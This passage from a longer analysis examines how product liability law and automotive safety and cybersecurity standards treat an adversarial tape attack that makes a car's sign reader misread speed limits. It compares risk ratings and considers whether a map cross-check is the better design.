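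This reasoning favors safeguards outside the model over more robust models. Suppose each of the million cars reads 10,000 signs a year. A defense that lowers accuracy on unaltered signs by 0.6 points, the smaller loss in the traffic sign study, would add 60 million misreadings a year to stop a few attacks. Most of these misreadings would be harmless, and later readings of the same sign would correct many of them, but a jury could still reasonably conclude that the map check is the better design.

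### The European defense for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive doesn't require the cyclist to propose an alternative design. The availability of a cheap map check would still be good evidence that the public is entitled to expect a safer car. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the cyclist couldn't prove the car defective just by showing that a competitor's car has the check or that the carmaker later added it through an update. Without this rule, companies might hesitate to improve their products.

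A carmaker whose car is defective can still avoid liability under the development-risk defense if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a carmaker cannot rely on the defense just because its own engineers had not read the research on altered signs.

For a car first sold in January 2027, this defense looks weak. Researchers had published attacks on stop signs ten years earlier, and in 2020 McAfee had made a Tesla speed up by putting tape on a speed limit sign. The carmaker could answer that nobody had tried this strip on this model. Whether that helps depends on how the court describes the defect. The model's reaction to one pattern may have been unknown, but anyone who followed the field could have found that the car speeds up based on a single reading that tape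 can falsify.

The broader description seems more convincing, because the test under the directive is whether the defect could be discovered, not whether somebody had already discovered it. Once researchers have published a class of attack, a company can test its own product against it. The defense would be stronger if the carmaker had tried every published method without success and an attacker then used a technique new to science.

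The defense also covers only defects that nobody could discover, so a discoverable defect doesn't qualify even if nobody could fix it. A carmaker can't use the defense by arguing that all learned models have adversarial examples, because that argument comes close to admitting that the company knew about the problem when it sold the car.

A carmaker may also be judged by knowledge that emerged after the car was sold. The directive refers to knowledge when the product reached the market or while it was under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can send updates keeps control. If a journal describes a new kind of attack in 2029 and such an attack injures someone in 2030, a court might well judge a connected car from 2027 by what researchers knew in 2030, although the directive's wording is open to dispute.

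Member states may also remove the defense. Those that already hold makers liable for undiscoverable defects can keep their rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exceptions to the defense must apply to specific types of products, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. In a country that made such an exception for cars, the cyclist could win even if nobody had known that tape could make a sign reader misread a sign.

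## How engineering standards decide whether an attack is a safety hazard

Engineers decide which dangers a car must withstand long before a jury compares it with a safer design. They usually follow published standards, three of which divide the dangers of a car's electronics by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and SAE International is an association of engineers.) *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) advises developers of self-driving cars to work with all three.

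### Why the taped sign fits none of them neatly

ISO (2018) limits ISO 26262 to hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electronics, such as a faulty memory chip that changes a speed limit reading from 30 to 80. No component has broken when the system misreads the taped sign, though an engineer could still call the misreading a malfunction because the system is supposed to report the posted limit. But ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), part of the withdrawn first edition, excluded "nominal performance," meaning how well a system works when it has no fault.

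ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fills that gap. It describes its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies," either in what engineers specified or in how well the system performs. A sign reader that misreads muddy signs has such an insufficiency, and one that misreads taped signs seems to have the same one. However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse," meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, such as hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car wrongly detects a driver's hands. Someone who tapes a sign is not using the car, so the cybersecurity exclusion is more likely to put the attack outside the standard.

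The remaining standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a car's first concept until its maker withdraws support. Someone applies the tape deliberately, so the attack fits this standard better than the others, even though passwords and encryption don't stop it.

Suppose a child puts a sticker on a speed-limit sign, and it happens to make a car read the limit as 80. ISO 21448 covers this accidental misreading. If an adult who has read about the attack deliberately puts an identical sticker in the same place, the sticker counts as a cybersecurity threat. The car's camera receives the same image in both cases, and the same repair would prevent any resulting crash.

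A company can easily miss a problem like this if neither its safety department nor its security department takes responsibility for it. The *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), which Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology wrote with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, notes that safety engineers have commonly had explicit instructions to leave out malicious action. Security engineers may regard a model's reading ability as outside their job.

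### The altered sign in a safety analysis

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (ISO 26262-3) covers the concept phase, in which engineers list a system's hazards and rate each one. The tape attack is strictly outside the scope of ISO 26262, but a team could use the same procedure to assess the hazard of a car accelerating toward 80 in a 30 zone.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). This hazard rates S3 because the car could hit a cyclist at high speed. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. Cars spend much of their time on streets with cyclists, so the rating is E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and C3 means that fewer than 90 percent of drivers could avoid the harm. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, 30 percent of drivers reacted too late,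 so the rating would be C3.

Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must work. If none of the ratings is zero, the level can be found by adding them. A total of 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. The surge scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D, the strictest level.

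The carmaker would probably dispute the last rating. Under the UN rules for driver-assistance systems, the driver remains responsible, and the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate" when a system does not fully follow traffic rules. If at least 99 percent of drivers would brake in time, the rating falls to C1 and the hazard to ASIL B. But the same rules recognize that drivers may rely too much on such systems, and a driver who has stopped watching the speed is less likely to brake in time.

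None of the three ratings depends on how often people put tape on signs. Exposure rates how likely the car is to be on such a street with a cyclist, not what causes the misreading. A carmaker therefore can't lower the ASIL by arguing that attacks are rare, although it can argue that the analysis shouldn't include them.

### The altered sign in a threat analysis

ISO/SAE 21434 uses a threat analysis and risk assessment. According to *ISO/SAE 21434*, a guide from the software company itemis, engineers identify what needs protecting, work out how someone might attack it, rate the damage and feasibility of the attack, and decide what to protect first.

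They rate the impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. For safety, they take the severity scale from ISO 26262, so S3 becomes "severe." The two procedures agree up to this point.

Attack feasibility is the ease of carrying out an attack successfully, and engineers rate it high, medium, low or very low. In one of the standard's suggested methods, they give points for each thing that makes the attack harder. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The tape might score as follows:

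| Factor | Before anyone finds the pattern | Once a photograph is public |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | A day or less: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24, low feasibility | 1, high feasibility |

The factors NHTSA dropped were much the same as the standard's, except that they included the time since someone discovered the flaw rather than the time an attacker needs.

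The score is sensitive to guesses. If an expert needs one month instead of six, the time is worth 4 points and the total falls to 11, which means high feasibility. The lower score is plausible because McAfee's researchers ended up with a single piece of tape, which trial and error might have found.

Finally, engineers combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Companies may design their own matrix, but in a common one a severe impact gives 3 at low feasibility and 5 at high feasibility. The two analyses then compare like this:

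| | Safety analysis | Threat analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the cyclist | S3 | Severe |
| Other ratings | E4, and C1 to C3 | Feasibility low, later high |
| Result | ASIL B to D | Risk value 3, later 5 |
| Effect of publishing a photograph | None | Raises the risk |

If the carmaker did only the threat analysis, it might give the tape a middling priority during design and discover years later that the priority should have been the highest. itemis notes that engineers must keep the analysis up to date and reconsider earlier decisions if an attack becomes easier. But by then the cars are on the road, and adding a map check may cost much more than it would have during design.

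### Why a failure rate cannot stand in for an attacker's choice

Safety engineers normally want a number for likelihood. *The Notion of Security Risk* explains that, under the general guide behind international safety standards, they estimate a hazard's severity, how likely it is to occur and how likely it is then to cause the worst harm. For random hardware faults, the ISO 26262 target at ASIL D is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of operation.

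The target therefore allows about four such failures a year in a million cars that each run for 400 hours a year. The earlier guess was that people tape 20 signs a year and 50 of these cars pass each one, which makes 1,000 passes. Using the earlier figures for steady misreadings (0.8), missed cross-checks (0.5) and acceleration (0.9), 360 of those passes would end in a surge, 90 times as many as the target allows for hardware.

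No data supports the number 20, so this argument for a safeguard is weaker than it looks. Engineers can test a thousand memory chips to learn how often the next thousand will fail, but they have no similar way to learn how many people will tape a sign next year. The number could rise to 2,000 within weeks if somebody posts a video showing how to do it, or stay at zero if nobody takes an interest.

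IET makes the same point about attacks in general. An attack that at first requires a government's resources may later be possible for an amateur with a downloaded program. Past data are useful for checking hardware failure rates but predict attacks poorly.

Attacks can also break the assumption that a system and its backup fail independently. If two cameras each misread a sign once in 10,000 times, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about once in 100 million times. But a strip of tape that fools one camera may also fool the other, in which case the errors are not independent. An intruder can also disable one safeguard and then attack the next. IET warns that extra components may give an attacker more to attack.

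Rating attack feasibility avoids false precision, but like the scores for the calendar attacks, it doesn't show whether anyone will try the attack. For a hazard this severe, engineers may do better to assume the tape is there and check that the car stays safe, because then they don't have to estimate how many people want to cause a crash.

### Safety standards that mention attackers

A clause in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics, comes closest to treating an attack as a safety matter. Under the 2010 edition, as quoted in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, engineers must determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action." If such an action is reasonably foreseeable and poses a security threat, they should carry out a security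 threats analysis.

For the factory robot arm, the clause would put a poisoned training set on the list of possible causes, alongside a broken sensor, if the poisoning was reasonably foreseeable. The standards for cars adapted the approach of IEC 61508, but ISO 21448, unlike IEC 61508, leaves attackers out.

The same chapter criticizes IEC 61508 for requiring only analysis and documentation, and no specific action to improve security. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries, goes further by requiring a security risk assessment and control over who can change a safety system. The chapter checks both standards against weaknesses that investigators had found at nuclear plants, including default passwords and staff charging phones from control-room computers, and concludes that the standards would not eliminate any of these weaknesses.

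Newer documents deal with machinery directly. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2023) summarizes IEC TS 63074, which focuses on deliberate attacks that affect a machine's safety controls but excludes physical manipulation such as rewiring. The orange badge involves no rewiring, so the specification may well apply to it, though it was probably written with networks in mind more than training data.

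### UN Regulation 155 as a condition of sale

Following a standard is usually voluntary, but in the EU and other places that apply the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a carmaker can't sell a new type of car that doesn't meet it. The United States does not apply the regulation. The regulation requires a carmaker to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and to make an "exhaustive risk assessment" of each vehicle type. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker ignored any threat on the regulation's list, left out proportionate protection or tested too little.

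The list includes "superfluous internet ports left open," which is close to the mistake in the Jeep. It doesn't include altered road signs. The nearest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and the example given is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. But the maker must also consider "any other relevant risk." Researchers have been publishing attacks on road signs since 2017, so the maker of a car that sets its speed by road signs would have trouble explaining why the risk wasn't relevant.

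Several of the required protections would not help. For example, the car must verify that the messages it receives are authentic, but a road sign carries no digital signature. For false sensor data, however, the regulation suggests comparing different sources of information, and the map check that the cyclist's lawyer would propose does this.

The regulation lists the safe operation of the vehicle first among the things an attack could affect. It therefore treats injury as something poor security can cause, but does not settle whether the vulnerability is a safety defect. It also makes carmakers answerable for models they buy from suppliers. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval and that they must pass security requirements down to suppliers whose parts could create a risk.

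In September 2026, a UN working group was discussing amendments on vehicles built in several stages, arrangements between approval authorities, and separate approval of components, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The amendments would therefore not add altered signs to the list.

### New rules for learned models and driverless vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, is ISO's first specification on AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and leaves hazard analysis to them. Its table of related publications lists no security standard. A team that follows it will closely examine its training data and its model's errors, but may still regard an attacker who uses tape to fool the model as outside its responsibility.

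Reports from drivers offer a way around this. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that engineers using ISO/PAS 8800 should base safety requirements partly on insufficiencies found while cars are in use. If drivers report that their cars speed up at a certain sign, the engineers can treat the misreading as an insufficiency and fix it before anyone knows who applied the tape or why.

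*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and probabilities for the AI component. According to the paper, this has not happened for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Setting such rates would be even harder for attacks, because nobody can say how many misreadings per million signs are acceptable when an attacker chooses the signs.

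ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. The next editions could change which attacks they treat as safety hazards.

UN bodies have moved toward judging the vehicle as a whole. On June 24, 2026, they adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and UN News (2026) adds that they need audited safety management systems. The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185, covers fully driverless buses as well as cars, so it could apply to a driverless shuttle but not to a system that reads road signs for a human driver.

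According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules depend more on a safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. This approach should suit attacks on learned models, because no fixed test can include every way an attacker could place a strip of tape.

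Manufacturers' future reporting duties are less clear. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make them report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. False laser echoes reach the shuttle's sensor but leave its control units intact, so a manufacturer might argue that it doesn't have to report the attack.

A parallel UN text is open to countries outside the European approval system, including the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the text takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

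### Analyzing faults and attacks together

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with the accident and works backward to its causes. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example of it. A version called STPA-Sec extends the analysis to attackers.

For the sign reader, engineers would first name the loss they want to prevent, an injury, and the hazard that leads to it, a car travelling far above the speed limit. They would then diagram the system's controllers and the commands they give, and look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, such as raising the speed to 80 when the real limit is 30.

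The engineers wait until then to ask what could lead to that command. Possible causes include mud on the sign, a strip of tape, an outdated map, or an intruder who writes 80 into the computer's memory. The engineers can address all but the intruder with one requirement, that the car must not speed up sharply because of a single unconfirmed source. They would need another safeguard against the intruder, who can get around that check.

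STPA-Sec's main advantage here is that it doesn't require an estimate of how often people put tape on signs. But without one, engineers may end up with dozens of possible causes and no way to decide which to address first. They could rank the causes using the severity and attack feasibility ratings from a threat analysis, so STPA-Sec complements such an analysis more than it replaces one.

### Whether to keep safety and security apart

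Safety engineers can count failures and repeat tests, while security engineers have to imagine what a clever opponent might try. Each job takes years of training, and someone asked to do both may do neither well. Some standards therefore separate the two completely. The OPC Foundation, an industry group that writes specifications for exchanging data between machines, excludes malicious attacks from one of its safety specifications and requires a separate threat analysis for the finished system.

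Safety and security also handle information differently. Safety improves when companies share reports of accidents and near misses, but a detailed report about the tape would teach others how to use it. They also work at different speeds, which IET describes as a conflict between a security culture of "fix immediately" and a safety culture of "fix after careful consideration." A security team might want to release a retrained sign reader within days, while the safety team would first want to know how it reads signs in the rain.

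But protecting against one danger can create another. IET gives the example of airliner cockpit doors. After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted doors that resist intruders and that pilots can lock from inside. In 2015, a suicidal co-pilot locked out his captain and flew an Airbus into the ground. The door worked as a security measure but defeated a much older safety measure, having two pilots in the cockpit.

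A combined safety case would require engineers to look for such conflicts. It would also make the carmaker responsible for addressing the taped sign. The carmaker would have to argue that a false speed reading can't cause a dangerous surge, whatever caused the reading, and support that claim with evidence from both its safety and security teams. The IET warns that in many organizations, the only managers who oversee both safety and security risks are so senior that they may lack the technical knowledge to judge them.

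Whether a risk is classified as safety or security also affects how far a company must reduce it. In Britain, companies must reduce safety risks as far as is reasonably practicable, adopting a safeguard unless its cost and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For security risks, the company often sets its own "risk appetite" and need not reduce the risk further once it falls within that limit. A carmaker that treats the surge caused by the tape as a security risk could therefore accept a danger that it would have to reduce if it treated the surge as a safety risk.

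This is the best reason to have one safety case for hazards that can injure people. The two teams can still use their own methods and keep sensitive details confidential. The IET similarly recommends that the disciplines work together coherently, but does not advocate merging them completely.

### What compliance proves

Courts and regulators treat compliance with a standard mainly as evidence. Britain's workplace safety regulator, for example, has used IEC 61508 since the late 1990s as a guideline for deciding whether to take enforcement action over harm from electronic systems.

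In an American negligence case, a carmaker could use its compliance with ISO/SAE 21434 as evidence of reasonable care, but that would not settle the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs lacked them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

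Strict liability concerns the product, not the maker's care, so some courts give standards even less weight. In 2018, the Supreme Court of California allowed evidence of industry custom in a design-defect case about a Toyota pickup, but only for certain purposes. Pennsylvania's highest court went further in 2023 and upheld a ruling that kept evidence of a scaffold maker's compliance with industry standards from the jury.

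Mandatory rules carry more weight, especially when a company breaks them. Under the Restatement, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce, while compliance is only one factor in the maker's favor. European law also gives more weight to a violation than to compliance. A carmaker can't escape liability by showing that its car has approval under Regulation 155. But if its risk assessment never considered altered signs, the cyclist could argue that the carmaker broke the regulation and ask the court to presume a defect. The carmaker would answer that altered signs are not on the list.

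Compliance has a clearer effect on market access. If a maker of a high-risk AI system follows a European standard that the EU has officially listed for the AI Act, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a listed standard would still not decide a liability case. European standards bodies have been drafting such standards, including one on cybersecurity, and their slow progress was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

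The three car standards are also weak evidence about any particular design, because they mostly govern how a company works. ISO/SAE states that its standard does not prescribe specific technology or solutions and that its use is "entirely voluntary." Two carmakers could both follow it even if one added a map check and the other recorded the tape as an acceptable risk.

That record could become the most important document in the case, particularly if the company rated an altered sign as severe and highly feasible and then did nothing. Regulation 155 requires the maker to keep its approval documents available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, so they may still exist when one of the last cars built injures someone.
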